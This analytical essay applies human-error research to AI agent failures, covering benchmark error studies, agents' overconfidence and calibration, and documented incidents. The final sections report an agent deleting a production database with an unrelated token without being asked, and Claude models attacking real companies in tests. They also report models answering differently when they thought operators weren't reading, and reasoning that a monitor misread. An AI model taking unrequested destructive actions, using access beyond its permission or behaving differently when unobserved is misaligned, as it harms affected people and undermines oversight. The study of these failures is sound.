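Slips and lapses were not the main failures that disappeared, although this looks like the pattern the claim predicts. Most of Granite's other failures came from estimating totals by reading through a table when it should have run a short program. That plan was wrong, and it is best classed as a rule-based mistake because the agent had a suitable tool and didn't use it. DeepSeek mostly avoided this mistake, and its remaining mistakes were different.

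DeepSeek's remaining mistakes were plausible. On one database task, it failed 10 of 30 runs because it calculated revenue by multiplying a product's base price by the order amount, when the order amount was already the revenue. When asked about "East", it included the Northeast and Southeast, which the data treated as separate regions. When a company was missing from the database, it sometimes substituted one with a similar name, although the correct answer was zero.

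Under the strict convention, most of these are probably rule-based mistakes. Multiplying price by quantity is a familiar way to calculate revenue, and DeepSeek applied it to a database where it didn't fit. The regions are harder to classify, because the agent may have reasoned its way to a theory of how the company divides its market. Substituting a company looks more like a false belief about what the user wants. Under the looser convention, any false belief about an unfamiliar database is knowledge-based, so nearly all of DeepSeek's failures qualify. The choice of convention can therefore move the knowledge-based share from a small minority to more than nine in ten.

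DeepSeek could often have avoided these errors by looking at the data. On one database task, it never failed, and in 27 of 30 runs it checked which region codes existed. On a similar task with spreadsheet-style files, it failed 10 runs, and in all 10 it had previewed only a few lines of each file. Its average success rate on one task rose from 53% to 88% when the instructions included hints to examine the database's structure first and to answer zero for a missing company. It could do the work once it had the right information, which suggests that many of the original failures came from mistaken assumptions.

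All three models date from 2025, and Roig ran them without extended reasoning. He works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the benchmark, and he formed the categories as he read. DeepSeek's 39 failures come from only four of the ten tasks, so a few awkwardly worded questions may account for much of its 92%.

### What a proper test would need

A proper experiment would run several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget. People would first confirm that every task is solvable and that its tests accept any correct solution. The experiment would also have to deliberately vary how novel the tasks are, which none of these studies did. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are novel, but they have no familiar versions to compare them with.

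For the disk-space task on the test server, there could be three versions of equal length that need the same commands:

- In the familiar version, the storage service behaves like a common one.
- In the lookalike version, it resembles that service but differs in one important way, such as deleting the volume along with the server.
- In the novel version, the service works in a way that has no close counterpart elsewhere, and the agent has to discover how.

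Slips and lapses should be about equally common in all three versions. Extra failures in the lookalike version would mostly be rule-based mistakes, and those in the novel version would mostly be knowledge-based. Suppose an older agent fails 60 of 1,000 runs on the familiar version and 110 of 1,000 on the novel one, while its successor fails 5 and 45. The extra failures fall only from 50 to 40, but their share of all failures on the novel version rises from 45% to 89%, which would support the claim. If the successor failed 5 and 9 instead, the extra failures would fall from 50 to 4, which would fit the view that capable agents learn and check first.

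The test would also need a record of what the agent believed when it acted. Asking the agent directly might prompt it to check those beliefs, so the harness could pause before each destructive command, copy the run, and ask only the copy what it intends, what it expects the service to do, and which instructions apply. An investigator could use the answers to distinguish slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, and the version of the task would help show which kind of mistake it was.

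The copy's answer might be a rationalisation unrelated to the action. To check this, the harness could give another copy the relevant fact, for example that the replica syncs in both directions. If that copy no longer empties the replica, the false belief probably mattered. Roig's hint was a rough version of this test, but it also included an instruction to examine the database, so it changed more than one thing.

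At least two people should label each failure without knowing which model produced it. They should see the whole run and be able to record more than one error. The results should include the number of failures per 1,000 runs as well as each type's share of failures. This is expensive for capable agents because they rarely fail. An agent that fails 2% of its runs needs about 5,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

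Existing data could begin to answer this question. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from the private code of start-ups, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The best model solved 17.8% of them, compared with 43.6% of the public tasks, but Deng and colleagues classified only the failures on public tasks. Kamiwaza also has runs by DeepSeek V3, which scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 92.2% for V3.1, a newer model with the same architecture. Roig read only the V3.1 runs. Reading the V3 runs in the same way would allow a direct comparison between two generations, though not between familiar and novel tasks.

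## Whether people and agents notice that their plan is wrong

The number of errors that remain depends on how many the actor makes and how often the actor notices and corrects them in time. The earlier formula gives n × p errors of each type, where n is the number of opportunities for that error and p is the chance of making it at each one. If d is the chance that the actor notices and corrects such an error in time, n × p × (1 − d) errors of that type remain. Even a rare type can make up much of what remains if the actor seldom notices it.

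### Why a mistake matches the plan

According to Alexander, to notice an error a person needs feedback about an action or its result, something to compare the feedback with, and a way to make the comparison. An agent can notice a slip by comparing the result with its intention. If it meant to clear the temporary folder and finds the parent folder gone, it can tell that it did something else. The same comparison doesn't reveal a mistake, because the result matches the intention. An agent that meant to empty the replica, for example, finds the replica empty.

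Pilots have the same problem when they mishear air traffic control. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to 8,000 feet and the pilot hears 9,000. When the pilot levels off at 9,000, the instruments show what the pilot expects. The controller can see the error by comparing the assigned altitude with the one flown. The other pilot may also catch it, because he or she heard the same message.

People and agents therefore notice a mistake only if the outcome is not what they expected, or if someone else points it out. Alexander describes a 1990 study in which Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they had noticed it. They noticed 39.5% of the errors from an unexpected outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. Another person had to intervene in 15.6% of cases. People can only report errors that they eventually notice, so the study doesn't show how many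 they missed.

Sellen found that an outcome exposes an error only if the person expects a particular outcome, can observe the real one, looks at it, and connects what they see with what they expected. The agent on the test server meets all of these conditions for disk space. It expects more free space, looks, and finds it. It also expects the main copy to stay the same, but has no reason to look there. Its only check succeeds, which makes the false theory seem better supported.

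Feedback can be misleading as well as incomplete. When pressure rose in the reactor at Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, so coolant escaped. According to BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability*, the control-room light showed that a command to close the valve had been sent, not that the valve had closed. Hot drain pipes, rising radiation and falling coolant pressure all pointed to a leak, but the leak lasted about two hours and twenty-two minutes. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, if the operators had realised that the valve was open and closed a backup valve, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience for the company.

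An agent gets similar feedback when a service reports that a delete command succeeded. The message confirms that the deletion happened, but not that the main copy is intact.

### What people notice in experiments

Experiments broadly support this account, though the differences between error types are less consistent than we would expect from the theory. In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (Allwood, 1984), which Alexander summarises, people noticed 87% of their execution errors but only 52% of their errors in choosing a solution method. Alexander treats the execution errors as slips and the method errors as rule-based mistakes.

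Almost all of the difference came from sudden realisations, which exposed 64% of execution errors but 23% of solution-method errors. Strange results exposed about a quarter of each kind. This fits the mechanism, because either kind of error can produce a strange result, but only an execution error also departs from the plan.

People noticed 69% of all their errors in this experiment. Given the figures for these two groups, they must have noticed only about a quarter of the other errors, which were mainly skipped steps and errors in higher-level mathematics. Alexander equates the mathematics errors with knowledge-based mistakes. The summary doesn't give them a separate rate, so the low rate may be mostly due to the skipped steps.

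People did worse in an earlier experiment, reported in Allwood and Montgomery's (1982) *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*. They noticed 25 of 56 errors, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value. Instructions to check each step in various ways eliminated nine errors, so people can find some of their errors when prompted.

The database experiment by Rizzo and colleagues (1987) gives figures for all of Reason's error types. Sixteen people thought aloud while they solved problems under two conditions. In the first, task complexity varied over four sessions. In the second, people had to find a different item in each session, but it was always in the same record. Alexander reproduces the results.

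| Condition and error type | Sudden realisation | Routine check | Suspicious result | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: slips and lapses | 72% | 7% | 4% | 16% |
| First: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 9% | 35% | 14% |
| First: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 10% | 57% | 18% |
| Second: slips and lapses | 82% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Second: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Second: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 2% | 37% | 32% |

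In the second condition, people missed knowledge-based mistakes about six times as often as slips and lapses, but in the first they missed all three types at nearly the same rate. Knowledge-based mistakes are therefore not always harder to notice than slips and lapses.

In both conditions, a suspicious result exposed only 4% of slips and lapses but a large share of knowledge-based mistakes. If a system produced no suspicious results, and people found no other way to notice the errors those results would have exposed, people in the first condition would miss 75% of their knowledge-based mistakes and 20% of their slips and lapses. An agent that empties a replica is in roughly this position, because nothing the service does looks odd.

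SKYbrary gives average self-detection rates of 86% for skill-level errors, 73% for rule-level errors and 70% for knowledge-level errors, without naming a source. The 86% figure matches an average that Reason calculated from several studies, including those by Allwood and by Rizzo and colleagues, so SKYbrary's figures are probably not independent evidence.

SKYbrary's figures for errors that people both notice and correct differ much more: about 70% for skill-based errors, 50% for rule-based mistakes and 25% for knowledge-based mistakes. Someone who sees that a result is wrong may still not know which belief produced it. If these rates apply to the usual mix of 61% skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based, about 18, 14 and 8 of every 100 errors would remain uncorrected. Knowledge-based mistakes would then rise from 11% of all errors to about 21% of those that remain, though skill-based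 errors would still be the largest group. Because the figures are so uncertain, the calculation mainly shows that correction can matter more than detection.

### What pilots and nurses notice at work

Alexander expected pilots to need outside help to notice their mistakes, because earlier research, including a study of nuclear power by Woods and colleagues, had suggested that errors in working out a new problem are the hardest to notice. She analysed 245 reports of errors on commercial passenger flights, after excluding many that didn't explain how the error was found. The table shows who noticed the errors for which she could identify both the type and the observer.

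| Who noticed | Skill-based errors | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made the error | 31 (19%) | 3 (10%) | 12 (50%) |
| The other pilot | 31 (19%) | 9 (31%) | 5 (21%) |
| Air traffic control | 96 (59%) | 17 (59%) | 6 (25%) |
| Other ground staff | 6 (4%) | 0 | 1 (4%) |

Pilots caught half of their knowledge-based mistakes but only 3 of their 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that someone applying an established rule feels sure of it and doesn't look for contrary evidence, while someone working out a new problem is unsure and checks whether the solution works. This matches Reason's description of how the two kinds of mistake feel.

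For agents, this means that noticing a mistake depends more on how confident the agent is than on how new the situation is. An agent that knows it is guessing about a replica may watch for signs that it is wrong, as these pilots seem to have done. An agent that never suspects the service is unusual is more like the pilots who made rule-based mistakes. So the errors most likely to go unnoticed may be those that count as knowledge-based only under the looser convention.

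Aircraft also give pilots feedback that a hosting service may not give an agent. In one report, a captain abandoned a landing without knowing that the automation would disconnect the thrust control system in those conditions. The engines stayed at full power and the aircraft went too fast, so the captain's misunderstanding soon had a visible effect.

The figures are less reliable as estimates of how often pilots notice each type of error. The study records who noticed the mistake in only 24 knowledge-based and 29 rule-based cases. Pilots often file these reports to gain immunity after a controller has seen them break a rule, which inflates the controllers' share. Pilots rarely report a slip that they corrected at once, so they almost certainly catch far more than 19% of their skill-based errors. The sample also omits errors that nobody noticed.

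Routine work can also hide errors completely. In Barker's 1962 observational study of nurses, an observer recorded 93 medication errors, and the nine nurses noticed none of them. Omitted doses were the largest group, at 37%. Staff copied the physician's orders onto a medication card and never compared the card with the original. An unexpected outcome also does little to reveal an error if people already have an ordinary explanation for the outcome. When a patient did badly because of an error, staff attributed it to the illness or to a reaction to the drug.

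People may also stop looking when part of what they see fits their expectations. In 1981, Van Eekhout studied 36 marine engineering officers in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. According to Alexander, the officers tended to rely on the confirming evidence they had to finish a task, without looking for anything that might contradict it.

### Errors planted in an agent's history

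Researchers can plant an error in an agent's run to test whether the agent recovers from it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues did this with nine models, all now old, in *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025). They cut recorded runs short, added a faulty tool call at the end, and let the agent continue. The fault was a wrong tool, an empty parameter, a wrong parameter name or a wrong parameter value. They compared how many tasks the agent completed with and without the fault.

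The largest Qwen2.5 model's task completion rate fell by 0.2 percentage points after an empty parameter and by 13 points after a wrong parameter value. This is probably because an empty parameter produces an error message, while a wrong value often produces a normal-looking answer to a different question. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tended to trust such answers and carry on.

Larger models didn't recover much better from wrong values. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 5.3 points after an empty parameter and 13.6 after a wrong value. The model ten times larger improved almost entirely on empty parameters. However, GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points after a wrong value, so even in 2025 the weakness was common among the open models but not universal.

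These planted values are closer to slips that produce no error message. They are not knowledge-based mistakes, because no theory led the agent to them. The experiment therefore suggests that visible feedback affects recovery at least as much as the type of error in Reason's classification does. A researcher could compare the types with the same method by planting a mistyped path in some runs and a false note about the replica in others, with equally clear feedback in both.

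### Agents that forecast success on tasks they fail

More recently, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents judge whole tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They used 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and three models: GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent attempted each task, and another agent running on the same model made separate estimates of the chance of success before the work, during it, and after seeing the finished patch. In a further version, the second agent had to search for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

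| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The agents' average estimates of their chance of success were all too high, and they missed failures much more often than they raised false alarms. Across all the models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

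They were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones. On the same kind of ranking score that Tan and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, GPT's estimates after the work scored 0.58, Opus's 0.55 and Gemini's 0.51. Their estimates before the work scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

The agents' estimates were less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, than giving every task the agent's overall success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GPT succeeded on 35% of its tasks, so an estimate of 35% for every task would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. GPT's own estimates scored 0.31, even after a bug hunt. The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini and 0.20 and 0.26 for Opus.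 A user would have needed earlier results to know the success rates, but with them could have ignored the agents' estimates.

In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the reviewing agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name that Chromium, the underlying browser software, used for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. If the missing name caused the failure, a guess about an unfamiliar system looked like a fact once it was in the code.

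Unlike an agent checking its own work, the reviewer in this experiment was a fresh copy of the model. To keep it from seeing the test results, it was allowed to read files but not run code, so it also lacked the unexpected outcomes that expose most knowledge-based mistakes. An agent that could run its patch might notice many more failures, as Rodionov's agents did when they compared their simulations with the game.

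The study also doesn't sort the failures by Reason's types. It shows that agents overlooked many wrong patches, but some of the failures they missed may have been slips. All three models are several months older than the newest ones, so the gap may have changed.

Even these overconfident estimates would often justify a check if agents acted on them. In the disk-space example, checking was worthwhile when the chance of being wrong exceeded 2%, and a reviewer that is 73% confident puts that chance at 27%. Only an estimate like Gemini's average of 99% before the work would lead the agent to skip the check. However, the reviewers gave these estimates because Kaddour and colleagues asked for them, and an agent at work may never estimate its chance of being wrong.

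### How much broken tasks could explain

A correct patch can fail if the task is broken, which would make a justified estimate look overconfident. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If 30 of the 100 tasks in this experiment were broken and their tests rejected every patch, all the measured successes would come from the other 70.

The effect depends on how many of the broken tasks the agents had really solved. If they solved the broken tasks as often as the sound ones, GPT's true success rate would be 35/70, or 50%. The last column gives an upper limit, which is the success rate if the agents wrote a correct patch for every broken task.

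| Model | Estimate after the work | Measured success | True success if broken tasks were as hard as sound ones | True success if agents solved every broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 57% |

On the more realistic assumption, the gap falls from 38 to 23 points for GPT, from 55 to 46 for Gemini and from 34 to 22 for Opus, so broken tasks would explain about a sixth to two-fifths of the overconfidence. At the upper limit, they would explain nearly all of it for Opus, most of it for GPT and a little over half for Gemini. Some broken tasks probably have tests that accept wrong patches, which would make the true gap larger.

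Broken tasks can't explain why the reviewers were so bad at telling good patches from bad ones. Under the realistic assumption, some correct patches that a perfect reviewer rated highly would fail the tests, but the reviewer would still score between 0.88 and 0.94. Even at the upper limit it would score at least 0.77, and none of the three models reached 0.6 in an ordinary review. The evidence that the models couldn't pick out the failures is therefore stronger than the evidence for how overconfident they were.

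### Doubt that comes regardless of the outcome

The agents became less confident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues took estimates of the chance of success when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Opus's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was lower than its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

This doubt was of limited use because it did not come mainly in the runs that failed. Opus's estimate fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. GPT's loss of confidence had no clear relationship to the outcome. Gemini is a partial exception, since its estimates at the last two points scored 0.64 at distinguishing success from failure, compared with 0.49 at the first.

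An engineer who stopped Opus whenever its confidence fell sharply would therefore have been at least as likely to stop a good run as a bad one. The reviewer may have been reacting to unfinished work. Opus's average estimate was 61% once it saw a completed patch.

This differs from what Alexander suggests about pilots, whose uncertainty seems to have helped them because it made them check whether their solution was working. The reviewing agents were also uncertain, but they were just as uncertain when the solution was right as when it was wrong, and they had no way to test it.

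### Asking for bugs

The wording of the request made some difference. Much like Van Eekhout's engineers, agents doing an ordinary review noted a patch's strengths and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. With the bug-hunting prompt, agents were instructed to look for problems such as edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate.

In one task, the patch added a new identifier to the list of fields that the book catalogue Open Library fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the existing code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and estimated a 25% chance of success. The patch failed.

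Lowering the estimates is useful only if they fall further for bad patches than for good ones. The table shows how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered each model's estimates and each model's score for distinguishing success from failure.

| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | Score, ordinary review | Score, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
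| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT lowered its estimates for the patches that passed as well as those that failed. Kaddour and colleagues could get more accurate estimates by applying a standard statistical adjustment to its ordinary ones, without a second review. Gemini and Opus lowered their estimates more for the patches that failed, which suggests that they had found some real faults. With 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically significant.

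A bug hunt cost about $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. That is a small expense compared with losing a set of benchmark results, and a developer can build the prompt into the harness so that the bug hunt doesn't depend on the agent doubting its work. But the prompt helps only when the reviewer can find the relevant fact. A reviewer could see the Open Library fault in the code, but couldn't tell from the agent's cleanup script for the test server that the replica syncs in both directions without also having the service's manual or settings.

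### A second model as a fresh pair of eyes

Kaddour and colleagues report that before the work began, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This seems to suggest that when an agent can't see what is wrong with its own plan, a second model would repeat the error.

However, each model estimated the chance that an agent running on that same model would succeed, so the three were not reviewing the same work. Because Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success. If a shared prediction counts as correct only when it is right for all three agents, a shared prediction of success is correct only when all three solve the task. Gemini solved 22 of the 100 tasks, so at most 22 of these predictions could have been correct. The 13% therefore mostly reflects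 the difficulty of the tasks and the models' overestimates of their success.

After the work, with the bug-hunting prompt, the models all agreed on 44% of tasks, but only 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Per 100 tasks, wrong shared predictions fell from about 76 to 27, and correct ones rose from about 11 to 17. Disagreement became a more useful warning, but the prompt may not account for the whole change, because the models were also judging finished patches this time.

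In a smaller but more direct test of a second reviewer, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own, using a sample of 25. Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches than GPT was, with an average estimate of 91% against 74%, and both scored 0.55 at separating good patches from bad. GPT was less confident in Gemini's patches than Gemini was, at 51% against 72%, but it was worse at separating good from bad, scoring 0.39 against Gemini's 0.57. The second model changed the level of confidence without improving the choice of patches to trust, though with so few patches a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

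The earlier results from Tan and colleagues, and from Naik and colleagues' guardrails, give more reason to use a second model. The guardrails also reviewed each call before the agent made it, so they could prevent harm that would be too late to prevent once the work was finished.

Part of the difference may come from what the reviewer knows. An air traffic controller can catch a misheard clearance because they know what the clearance was. A second pilot who had misheard the same message would be no help. Similarly, a second model that reads the same code and the same misleading label as the first is unlikely to notice the first model's mistake, especially if both learnt the same usual meaning of "replica" in training. A reviewer that also has the service's manual, or can inspect the main copy after a small test deletion, has a better chance of finding the error, even if it runs on the same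 model.

### Training agents to state their confidence

Developers can also try to make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The main training reward for that number was

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent earns most on average by stating its true chance. If that chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns an average of 0.79, and one that states 90% earns 0.43.

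The training worked well by the usual measure. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 on a set of simulated household tasks. In recorded runs from three environments, including a simulated online shop, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt.

Some of this came from cues unrelated to whether the plan is right. In two of the three environments, the number of steps and the length of the output predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained confidence did. When Hathidara controlled for both, the trained confidence still predicted the outcome to some extent, while the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance.

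The trained agent mainly learnt to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Recognising a difficult task can still be useful, because it could prompt an agent to read the manual before touching the replica. But an agent that only expects to fail doesn't know which of its beliefs is false, and it may be no better at noticing that its plan is wrong once it has chosen one.

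Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a separate statistical model to the runs of an unmodified agent. The model used up to 48 features, such as how the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words changed from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.656 to 0.031, but the score for telling success from failure rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

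Both results are possible because calibration concerns averages. If an agent solves 10% of its tasks and always states 10%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks it will solve. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular deletion is safe needs estimates that tell success from failure. The method did this better on easier questions. On a set of factual questions, the score for telling success from failure rose from 0.655 to 0.752.

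Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on several sets of tasks and applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks absent from its training data. It had the smallest gap between confidence and success of the methods they compared. This is encouraging for unfamiliar work, though a new benchmark may not include systems whose behaviour the agent misunderstands. The full set of features is also available only after a run ends, which is too late to stop a deletion. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same approach could work on unfinished runs.

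Both methods also rely on scores, which can miss delayed harm. If the records count the emptied replica as a success, training on them would make the agent, or the model that monitors it, more confident the next time it had the same false theory.

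## What documented incidents show

Errors in live systems can do harm that benchmark scores don't measure. Reports of such incidents usually describe the damage well but give much less detail about what the agent intended or believed. Reports of the PocketOS deletion in April 2026 have this weakness. Security tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations provide better evidence, because Anthropic kept the logs and could replay them.

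### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

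To send the request, the agent needed a token, a string that lets software act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. A single request to Railway then deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups in the same volume.

The latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

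The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Railway eventually recovered all the data, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but deleting a volume through its programming interface (API) had made the backups look unavailable. The API also deleted volumes immediately, while customers who used the dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

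Crane complained that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware read his post as accepting some of the blame, while The Daily WTF also questioned PocketOS's decision to keep the token in its code.

### Classifying each step

The agent went wrong in several ways, and most of them fit more than one of Reason's classes.

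| What the agent did | Possible classes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to delete a volume to fix a credential mismatch | Rule-based mistake (a familiar reset that didn't fit) or knowledge-based mistake (a false diagnosis) | Its reasoning about the cause of the mismatch |
| Used a token from an unrelated file | Violation, or a mistaken belief that it could use any token in the project | Any instruction about credentials, and what it knew about the token's purpose |
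| Deleted the volume without asking | Violation, lapse or rule-based mistake | Whether it considered the rule, and whether it thought the rule applied |
| Deleted production data when it meant to change only staging | Slip, rule-based mistake or knowledge-based mistake | Which volume it meant to delete, and why it expected production to be safe |

Deleting the Railway volume without asking may have been a violation, depending on whether the agent thought its rule applied. As the agent quoted it afterwards, the rule forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, but a careful engineer would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a volume. If the agent saw that too, it committed a violation. If it took the rule to cover only git, it made a rule-based mistake, and if the rule had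 dropped out of its working context, it had a lapse. The agent also had a rule against guessing, but it couldn't knowingly break that rule unless it realised it was guessing.

The agent's belief about staging best fits the idea of acting decisively on a wrong picture of the situation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". That is a reasonable expectation of a staging environment, and Abdelwahab himself writes that Railway's environments keep an action in one from reaching another. The mistake was rule-based if the agent carried the expectation over from other platforms, and knowledge-based if it inferred it from what it saw of Railway's setup. The agent may also have meant to delete a different volume and copied the wrong identifier, which would be a slip. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains whether staging and production shared a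 volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

The incident fits the claim about residual errors under the looser convention, unless the agent simply copied the wrong identifier. The published facts are not enough to tell whether it also fits under the strict convention.

People misunderstood the system too. Crane didn't know that a token made for managing domains could delete a production volume. When he reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". But the agent ran a destructive command based on its misunderstanding, when it could probably have checked the volume's contents in seconds. Even a very small doubt would have justified looking under the earlier rule for when to check, but the agent either had no such doubt or didn't act on it.

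### Why "I guessed" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, then published its answer as a confession. By then, the agent had information showing that the deletion was a disaster and that its user wanted an explanation. A language model can write a plausible explanation from that alone, whatever led to the deletion. The answer also opens by quoting the rule against guessing, which makes "I guessed" a natural continuation.

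The word "guess" implies that the agent knew it was unsure, but an agent that had taken the separation of staging and production for granted, or had copied the wrong identifier, might well have apologised in the same words. The agent's statement that it had violated every principle it was given is no better evidence that it knew at the time that it was breaking a rule.

Other parts of the answer are easier to check. The agent said it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared. A log of its commands would show whether that was true, but the log alone wouldn't show what the agent had expected to happen.

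Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much such answers depend on the question. Researchers paused recorded runs in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, asked the model about the situation, and sampled its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access a company's system. With nothing else changed, the researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

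The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions without the model's reasoning and about 1% with it, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated.

### False information in the test instructions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) first described three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding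 between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

The models therefore started with a false picture of their surroundings because people had given it to them. They had not carried it over from a familiar system or worked it out themselves, so it wasn't yet their error in Reason's sense. The important question is how they responded to evidence that the instructions were wrong.

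In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted under a false belief and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It withdrew much of this in September. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence in ways that justified continuing.

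The reassessment relied partly on replays, in which researchers took the log up to a chosen point, changed some of the evidence, and let the model continue. Like the test proposed for the disk-space task, a replay can show whether a false belief drove the action. The method is imperfect because the edited history and simulated responses may not match the original test, and the model may continue harmful behaviour already in the log. Still, it does test the cause, and nobody has reported such a test for PocketOS.

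### A real company that seemed to be in scope

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information in its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

The model correctly identified the company as real in its reasoning but was wrong about permission. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

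The replays support the idea that this belief affected its actions. The model acted against the company in about 69% of replays with the original evidence, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A direct prohibition in a user message reduced it to zero.

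This is most likely a rule-based mistake. In a security exercise, a reachable system with the target's name usually belongs to the exercise, and the model seems to have applied that pattern where it didn't hold. The model also mistook the same company for its target in all four runs.

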